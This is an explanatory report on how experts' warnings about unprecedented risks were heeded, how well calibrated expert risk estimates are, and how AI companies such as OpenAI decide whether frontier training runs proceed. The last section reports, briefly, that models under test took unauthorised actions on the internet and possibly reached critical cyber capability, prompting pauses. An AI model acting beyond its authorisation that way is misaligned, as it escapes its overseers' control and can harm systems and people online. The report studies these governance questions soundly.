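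Cases in which experts advised against going ahead fill part of the gap. Nobody can check whether a refusal was right either, because nobody learns whether the harm would have happened. But these cases do show who was able to say no and when others listened.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and four colleagues suggest in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, that scientists might do so in 10 to 30 years.

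In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group included researchers who had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and that most members had at first doubted such bacteria could pose a major risk. Two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, counted two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group.

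Scientists are easier to believe when they argue against their own research plans. At Asilomar and in the collider reviews, most of the experts stood to gain if the work continued. The 2024 group was not neutral either, since it included biosecurity specialists such as Thomas Inglesby, who had argued with Ron Fouchier over the bird flu experiments. But the biologists in the group who were giving up their own plans had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

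Mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. They would probably also escape many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability.

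Most of the reassurances experts used in earlier cases don't apply to mirror life. The collider physicists could point to cosmic rays, but mirror life has no natural analogue, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. At Asilomar, biologists relied on bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered a modern version of this containment and rejected it because the bacteria might evolve past the restriction or somebody might make a mistake. Once a restricted version existed, someone else could also remove its safeguards with comparatively little trouble. Deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar conference had left off its agenda, was a main reason for the 2024 group's refusal.

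The group also thought that not creating mirror bacteria would mean giving up few benefits. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. This made agreement easier than in the gain-of-function dispute, where the two sides disagreed about the benefits as well as the risks.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to create them. Scientists could gather some of the evidence safely, for example by studying how isolated mirror molecules interact with immune systems, but the group did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

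Scientists disagree more about the research that might lead to mirror life than about mirror life itself. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But many biologists study mirror molecules for other purposes, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. The 2024 group wanted to prevent anyone from producing the most important components of a mirror cell, without restricting work on individual molecules or most research on artificial cells.

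At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently make mirror life possible. A chemist developing a mirror-molecule drug has more to fear from this warning than from the first, because it could lead to limits on work that is useful and harmless in itself.

*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Others disagree about whether to impose a ban at this stage, according to 虎嗅网. Waiting makes some sense because nobody can build a mirror organism yet, and a law written today might prohibit too much or too little. But a ban would also cause the least disruption now, before any laboratory or company depends on the work.

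Earlier advice against creating mirror life had little effect. Ireland writes that scientists first warned against it in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China funded projects to create it, some as recently as 2019. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged these warnings but said that nobody had previously analyzed the risks thoroughly.

The response since 2024 has been stronger. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, meetings to scrutinise the findings were planned in Manchester, Singapore and other places. Specialists in research compliance and science policy also joined the discussion. After a workshop on biosafety and biosecurity, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) published a commentary, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*.

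In July 2026, the United States Government included the "creation of mirror organisms" in the research that federal agencies may not fund. The ban appears in a footnote to the policy on gain-of-function research and mentions only the organisms, not the components that the 2024 group also wanted to control. 虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against mirror life by September.

The most important American funders have therefore followed the main advice, and Ireland knows of no group now trying to make a mirror organism. This is encouraging but weak evidence that experts can stop dangerous research, because no one had to close a working laboratory.

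### The Apollo quarantine

The United States had far more at stake when it sent astronauts to the Moon. For years before the first landing, officials worried that the Moon might have microbes that could survive the journey to Earth and cause disease. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, NASA planned to quarantine the people, instruments, samples and vehicles that had come into contact with lunar material.

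Before Apollo 11, nobody knew that the Moon was sterile. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* points out that finding out was one of NASA's goals for the mission, so the same trip that would test for lunar life might also bring an infection back to Earth. When the crew returned in July 1969, NASA isolated them for 21 days at its Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston and also quarantined 24 employees who had come into contact with lunar material. The astronauts stayed healthy, and tests on them and the samples found no unexpected life.

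This looked like a success for half a century, until the historian Dagomar Degroot published his archival research in the journal *Isis* in 2023, in a paper called *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* He described "numerous containment breaches" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East) and thought they would probably have exposed life on Earth to lunar microbes if any had existed.

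Some of the worst breaches of the Apollo 11 quarantine happened before the astronauts reached Houston. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* explains that the capsule vented as it came down, which could have released microbes into the atmosphere. After splashdown in the Pacific, the astronauts left through an open hatch. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been on board.

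The medical tests could not make up for this. They might have revealed a lunar infection during the three weeks in Houston, but any microbes that escaped from the capsule would already have been in the sea. Fermi had measured his pile before each new step, whereas NASA got its most informative measurements after the exposure they were meant to guard against.

NASA knew there was some risk but went ahead. Hackaday's *The Fake Moon Landing Quarantine* (2023) summarizes Degroot's argument that NASA's priority was to protect the astronauts and the mission, and that most of the money and engineering effort went toward that. Protecting the astronauts could conflict with protecting Earth. Keeping the hatch shut would have been safer for the ocean, but it would have left three men sealed in a floating capsule.

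NASA's priorities can fairly be defended. The dangers to the crew were obvious and immediate, whereas lunar microbes were a remote possibility, and the Moon did turn out to be lifeless. But the low probability did not settle the matter, because the harm could have spread to people who had no part in the mission. The quarantine, in Degroot's words, "looked like a success only because it was not needed", so the lifeless Moon does not show that the procedure was sound.

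NASA relaxed its precautions once it had evidence. Live Science's *Should the Moon Be Quarantined?* reports that by the end of the programme, crews were quarantined only before launch, to make sure they weren't about to fall ill in space. With new missions returning material from space, a former Pentagon strategist and a biologist who studies invasive species now want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon. Gizmodo's *Biologists want NASA to build a quarantine lab for alien germs* reports that they don't trust any laboratory on Earth to hold a dangerous alien organism. Their plan would at least test the material before it reached Earth.

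### SCoPEx

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* describes a plan to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, from a balloon. The researchers would then observe how the particles spread and compare the result with computer simulations.

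The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon's equipment and would have released nothing.

Opponents therefore had little reason to fear the flight itself, but they objected to what it might lead to. That February, Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* pointed out that the flight's stated purpose was to prepare for a later release of particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, feared more broadly that governments would use geoengineering as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and that temperatures would jump if somebody started spraying particles and then abruptly stopped.

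The council also complained that nobody had talked to it. Harvard's advisory committee for the project had promised to engage with those affected "at the appropriate time", but according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Sami Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, the lack of dialogue crossed a culturally sensitive boundary.

That committee had influence because the company due to launch the balloon, Swedish Space Corporation, had agreed to wait for its advice. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University*, the company called a recommendation to proceed "a basic prerequisite for the flight". It called the flight off on 31 March 2021. Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported in The New York Times that the committee recommended suspending all test flights until it could give final advice based on "robust and inclusive public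 engagement in Sweden".

Accounts differ about who was responsible for the cancellation. SRM360 attributes it to the Swedish government, which owns the company. The company said it decided in agreement with Harvard after talking to experts and other interested parties. The Harvard Crimson and Goering (2021) emphasise pressure from the Saami, and Goering adds environmental groups. These explanations are compatible, since a state-owned company has reason to avoid a public dispute over one customer's balloon.

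The committee asked for a pause but did not declare SCoPEx too dangerous. According to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the pause would probably delay the launch until 2022. Johanna Sandahl, president of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, went further and called for a permanent worldwide stop, in a statement carried by Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*. Harvard ended SCoPEx in 2024 without having flown the balloon.

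Stopping SCoPEx meant that the researchers never got the measurements they wanted for checking their simulations. In Harvey Brooks's terms, they had a question they could not yet answer and a fairly safe way to make progress on it. A supporter of small steps would say that this was the time to learn, and that a decision about larger releases could come later. Opponents reply, with some justification, that a staged approach is cautious only if people are really willing to stop at a later stage, and that each successful stage makes stopping harder.

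### What made a refusal possible

| | Mirror life | Apollo 11 | SCoPEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the concerns arose | At least a decade before anyone could build an organism | Years before the landing | Before the first equipment flight |
| What people had invested | Some research grants | A national space programme | A university project with some private funding |
| Who could stop it | Funders, and legislators if they chose to act | NASA, which ran both the mission and the quarantine | The company launching the balloon, guided by an advisory committee |
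| Pressure from rivals | None known | A race with the Soviet Union | Little |

Raising concerns early did not ensure that they were heeded. Officials had years to consider the risk of lunar microbes, and the 1992 warning about mirror life came long before the one that governments acted on. An early warning is useful mainly because little has been spent on the project, and that advantage is lost if spending continues while people decide what to do. By 1969, redesigning the capsule or the way it was recovered would probably have put the landing date at risk.

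Whether a warning is heeded seems to depend more on the position of the person who can refuse than on expertise. Compton kept the Chicago pile secret from the university's president because he expected the president to say no. Harvard's researchers needed someone else's launch site, so they could not keep their plan from its owner, who had little to lose by refusing. NASA ran Apollo itself, and anyone there who insisted on a tighter quarantine would have had to accept a delay in the race with the Soviet Union.

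Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the favourable ones occurred together. Both rejected projects were small, had no serious rivals, and offered benefits that were distant or available by other means. The scientists who followed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA gave up more, but only for several months.

Mirror life may become a harder test of whether expert warnings are heeded. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop it is growing, and that continued progress could lower the cost and increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. An American funding ban has little effect on laboratories in other countries.

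## How accurate are expert estimates of unprecedented risks?

Nobody can check the estimates that mattered most in these cases. The physicists before Trinity, for example, were judging a single event. To learn how well experts make such judgments, researchers have to test them on questions whose answers become known later, such as the value of a physical constant or the number of deaths in an epidemic. They look for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an expert gives a hundred ranges and is 90 per cent sure of each, about ninety should contain the true value.

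Usually far fewer do. Weather forecasters are an exception and are quite well calibrated. They typically have years of practice in stating probabilities, and they find out the next day whether it rained, which people who judge unprecedented hazards never do.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, which shows how far off they think it might be. Better measurements later show whether the bar was long enough. Henrion and Fischhoff made this comparison for 306 estimates of particle properties in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986). Only 2 per cent of the true values should have fallen outside the physicists' 98 per cent ranges, but 7 per cent did. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

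One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later it turned out to be wrong by 0.6 per cent, three times the standard deviation, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. This was a small argument failure, since the mistake was in an input he took as given.

*Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's chart of measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, in which the accepted value moved by much more than the error bars. Between 1935 and 1941, the measurements converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. Some physicists proposed that the speed of light was changing. Anyone who judged those measurements by how well they agreed would have trusted them too much.

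Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured values and u₁ and u₂ are their stated uncertainties. If errors followed the familiar bell curve, z would exceed 2 in 4.6 per cent of pairs and would almost never exceed 5.

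| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Several laboratories measuring the same thing | 35% | 12% |

Moderate disagreements were a few times more common than they should have been, and very large ones were tens of thousands of times more common. The excess of very large disagreements matters more for first-of-a-kind hazards, where people often want to know whether a quantity could be very different from what they expect. The strength of the xenon poisoning at Hanford was a surprise of this kind.

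Bailey attributes many large errors to causes that nobody had considered. Physicists at a collider near Geneva spent years measuring the mass of a particle before discovering that current leaking from local electric railways was affecting their magnets. Checking a result under different conditions catches some of these errors, but nobody can change all the equipment, methods, theories and people at once.

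He also found that important measurements, such as those of physical constants, were not necessarily accurate. Six leading national laboratories did very well on physical standards such as mass and length, with few large disagreements, but they had many more in chemical analysis, such as measurements of mercury in salmon. A laboratory's good record on one task was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

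### Forecasts of populations, energy and disease

Forecasters of human affairs have done worse than physicists. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, examined the United Nations' 1972 projections of each country's population in 1985 and official US forecasts of energy production and use in 1990. The forecasters had given low, middle and high figures, and he generously assumed they meant there was only a 68 per cent chance that the true value would fall between the low and high figures.

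About a quarter of the energy forecasts were wrong by more than a hundred times their stated uncertainty. Shlyakhter left these out because ordinary uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain them. Among the remaining forecasts, large errors were still far more common than a bell curve would predict.

Experts remained overconfident even as their knowledge improved. Energy forecasts made in 1987 had somewhat smaller errors than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the actual values fell outside them about as often. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime likewise came closer to the true value, but their errors remained just as large relative to their error bars.

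As a practical remedy, Shlyakhter proposed widening every stated range by a factor calculated from past errors in the same kind of estimate. This is sensible for next year's energy forecast. For a hazard with no precedent, someone must first decide which past estimates count as the same kind, and this is Knight's problem of how to group cases.

Epidemics show that overconfident experts can err in either direction. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports an informal survey, taken during the pandemic, in which experts gave ranges they expected to be right 75 per cent of the time. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside those ranges, and deaths and infections by the end of the year were much worse than most of the experts had predicted. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts had predicted something more severe than what happened. A decision-maker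 who learns that experts are overconfident should therefore widen the range on both sides, and has no general reason to assume that the danger is greater than the experts think.

Laypeople in the COVID-19 survey were even less accurate and more overconfident than the experts, and this held for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. So the survey is not a reason to ignore experts.

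### The space shuttle

Errors can be much larger when people estimate the chance of a rare failure in a complicated machine. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, recorded that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. Feynman questioned the managers' "fantastic faith in the machinery", pointing out that if they were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

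NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, about one in 68. The engineers' estimate was therefore close, while the managers' was off by a factor of more than a thousand. This is a rare case in which people stated probabilities for a new technology and the technology was then used enough to show whose were closer. Estimates for a hazard that could happen only once can't be checked this way.

### The Reactor Safety Study

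The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen, was a far more elaborate attempt to estimate the chance of accidents that nobody had seen. It used accident trees to calculate probabilities for long chains of component failures in commercial reactors. Weinberg had called accident trees of this kind obviously suspect three years earlier.

Some officials were nervous about undertaking the Reactor Safety Study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and that Stephen Hanauer, a senior regulator, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's report had a harsher reception than any regulatory report before it, with critics attacking its comparisons with other risks, its incomplete data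 and its flawed calculations.

The regulators then asked seven outsiders with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the Reactor Safety Study. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), they were responding to letters from Congressman Udall, who chaired a House committee. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its margin of error, but could not say by how much.

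Lewis and colleagues had found mistakes in both directions and had no way to weigh one against the other. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire, so it overstated the risk. It also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together, and this probably understated the risk. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes contributed as little as the study claimed. Like Weinberg, they pointed out that nobody could ever prove an accident tree complete.

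Their chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, said "That's exactly right" when the interviewer in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television program *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether he meant that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed. It accepted most of the criticisms, but *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had probably overstated it. EPRI's view should be treated with some caution because it worked for companies that owned reactors, but it had also examined the issues in more detail than Lewis's group. Specialists can agree about most of the flaws in an analysis and still disagree about how far to trust its result.

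Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and called the study the most complete picture available of reactor accidents. They recommended that regulators keep using the method to find out how accidents might unfold and which kinds mattered most, but generally avoid absolute probabilities unless there were enough data. Where data were lacking, they thought analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressured to put numbers on what they could not quantify. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

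The study's ranking of dangers soon proved useful, even though nobody could vouch for its estimates of total risk. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the regulators' priorities did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the operators misread what was happening.

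### Scoring the experts

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. It starts with a question precise enough to have an answer. In October 2005, researchers surveyed public health and technology experts about the H5N1 bird flu virus. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they asked for the probability that the virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, able to pass through at least two generations of human cases. This is more precise than asking whether a pandemic was likely.

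Even when the question is precise, analysts must decide which experts to believe. The Reactor Safety Study was the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment, and it revealed large differences of opinion (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Panels usually ask the public to trust them because of their credentials. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed that analysts should test the experts instead.

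In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions the analysts care about and a set of test questions, often about ten. The test questions come from the experts' field, and the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

The analysts then calculate two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures calibration. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the stated ranges. Three or more would fall outside only 7 per cent of the time, and five or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. The second score rewards informative answers. For example, an estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more useful than an estimate of 3 to 90 per cent.

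Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight far more than informativeness does, so an expert cannot make up for bad predictions by sounding precise.

One team used the method to estimate the damage that invasive species had done to fishing and other activities in the American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 test questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats would land in 2006. The best had a statistical accuracy of 0.45 and the worst about one in a billion. Only two of the nine received any weight in the combined estimate. Weighting all nine equally would have hardly changed the median, but the ranges would have been 34 per cent wider on average and less accurate on the test questions.

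*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts across 49 studies were accurate enough to pass a conventional statistical test. Colleagues can't easily identify the accurate experts beforehand. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

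This casts some doubt on the hazard reviews, whose organisers mostly chose people by reputation. However, the tests measure how well people state their uncertainty, and Hans Bethe's contribution before Trinity was mainly an argument that other physicists could check. A badly calibrated physicist can still produce a sound bounding argument. Calibration matters most when a decision-maker has only the expert's probability to rely on.

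### How well the weights work

Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours the performance-weighted panel.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi therefore set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights gave better results in 42 of the 49 studies. The researchers also tested whether the best experts had just been lucky by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have landed in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it did so in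 20.

Some experts are better at this than others, but it is hard to pick them reliably. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level with 20 experts and 16 test questions, leaving out three questions could move an expert from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the method in general but do not validate any particular set of weights. An expert's score may also depend on the scoring rule. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five rules on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and finds that they behave differently.

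On the questions held back for scoring, the weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the unweighted ones, with an average accuracy of 0.43 against 0.54. They still scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff, and for fisheries or food prices it probably is. Someone deciding whether to risk an irreversible disaster might reasonably prefer a wider range that is less likely to leave out the true value.

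### Questions that resemble the unprecedented

The method depends on test questions that closely resemble the real ones. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their scores don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field. The Great Lakes team wanted estimates of fish landings in 2025, so it could test its experts on landings in 2006. Nobody can write a test question with a known answer that is as close to the question of whether the atmosphere will ignite.

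Colson and Cooke describe the ideal subject for expert elicitation as something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have related results in other organisms. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Much of the dispute over misuse of dangerous pathogens would then be unsuitable for elicitation.

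An analyst can partly check expert estimates of an unprecedented hazard by splitting it into steps and testing the experts on each. In 1975, an analyst could have asked biologists how long a weakened bacterium would survive in the gut, then checked their answers with an experiment. AI developers are better placed than most to do this because they train new models often. Before a training run, they could ask experts for ranges on the model's loss, its scores on particular tests or how often it will break its instructions, and check the answers within months. An expert who did badly on these questions would deserve little trust on harder ones.

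A high score would prove less, because someone may predict test results well without any special insight into whether a far more capable model would cause a catastrophe. Similarly, the national laboratories that excelled at measuring mass did not excel at measuring mercury. Splitting the hazard into steps also has the same problem that Lewis's group found in accident trees, because experts can be tested only on the steps that somebody has listed.

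Ten or twenty test questions can show that an expert's 90 per cent ranges are too narrow, but it would take thousands or millions to show whether the expert can tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in a million chance. Even the bird flu survey, which had a definite deadline, provided little evidence about whether an expert who said 10 per cent was more accurate than one who said 30, since a single outcome is compatible with both.

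### When experts disagree

If two groups of experts give very different probabilities, at least one is badly wrong, and a decision-maker should be less certain than either group sounds. The disagreement can also show where research would help. Better accident records, for example, might narrow the gap between Marc Lipsitch's and Ron Fouchier's estimates of pandemic risk.

When experts disagree, their estimates alone don't show who is right, and averaging them isn't neutral because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of the shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which treats the two estimates as equally far off in proportion, is about 1 in 3,000, lower by a factor of fifteen. Both methods are defensible, but both results are lower than the rate at which NASA lost shuttles.

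Agreement among experts does not prove that they are right. Bailey found that physics measurements were more likely to agree when they appeared close together in time, which suggests that shared methods or expectations had influenced them. Experts on a new hazard often have the same training and have read the same few papers, so ten of them may provide much less information than ten independent opinions would.

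Sometimes disagreement between experts does not affect the decision. Suppose one group puts the chance that a new AI system causes a global catastrophe at 1 in 20 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If a government would not accept a risk above one in a million for a disaster on that scale, both estimates are reasons to hold back. Even the lower estimate would have to be a thousand times too high for the risk to be acceptable.

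## How do AI companies decide whether a training run may go ahead?

AI companies mostly make this decision themselves. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed the start of a run. Each company chose when to stop or delay and what it would need before going ahead. Both were preparing to go public, which made delay expensive.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused work after AI models it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. After discovering the first incidents in July, the company stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use online tools, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release.

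On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It treated the uncertainty as a sufficient reason to stop that work, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

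OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before releasing it. At the higher "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

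Neither announcement names the people who decided. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision. Those leaders are responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

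OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training, but OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had begun in late July. Outsiders learned of the pause after it had ended, too late to comment on whether two weeks was long enough.

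The largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. Before starting it, the company wanted to train and test models on a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Like other staged approaches, this one could miss a problem that appears only at full scale. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

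Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra's release and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the federal government's review process for such models was voluntary and that its details were not public. Knowing how capable Astra was would have helped an outsider judge the danger, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI's new safeguards worked.

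Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. But he told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

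On 25 September, OpenAI reported another incident, from the previous weekend, and said that it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, wrote that the company had stopped all inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems. Kahn concluded that OpenAI's August security improvements had been insufficient.

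This time the conditions for restarting were more specific. OpenAI would wait until it had confirmed the fault was fixed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It could tell fairly definitely whether a known fault was fixed, but fixing it would not show that there were no others, and how much red-teaming is enough is a matter of judgment.

OpenAI published a technical report within a week of the September incident, so outsiders learned more, and sooner, than they had in the summer. They still depended largely on the company's account, but an incident on the internet can leave traces outside the company. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said that week that it had found evidence of another possible incident involving an OpenAI model on the same weekend. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

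It isn't clear exactly when OpenAI resumed the training it had stopped in September, or who approved the restart. By mid-November it was arranging for outside evaluators to examine its models throughout training, so it had either restarted or expected to soon.

### A written case before training

On 28 September, three days after reporting the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines on how a company should decide whether to start or continue a frontier training run, which trains a model expected to match or exceed the most capable existing ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

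Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. People disagree about whether even a good safety case could support a decision of this size.

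*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. It begins with a written argument that the run is safe enough. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or a vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any member of the group can veto the run.

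The dissenting report is meant to reduce the chance of argument failure. People who have spent months preparing a run may not notice what they have left out, or may not want to look. Edward Teller's reactor committee similarly tried to think of accidents that a reactor's designers had missed. But the committee advised a government agency, whereas the dissenter at OpenAI works for the company that wants to train the model and may be criticising people who will later have a say in the dissenter's career.

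Individual vetoes protect better than a majority vote, because one worried leader can stop a run that everyone else supports. However, all the named veto holders are OpenAI executives, and two of the three positions are in research. They may still be cautious, as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit to common limits on training.

The head of safety may be the most important of the three. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. She would therefore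 hold a veto and supervise many of the people best able to advise her on when to use it.

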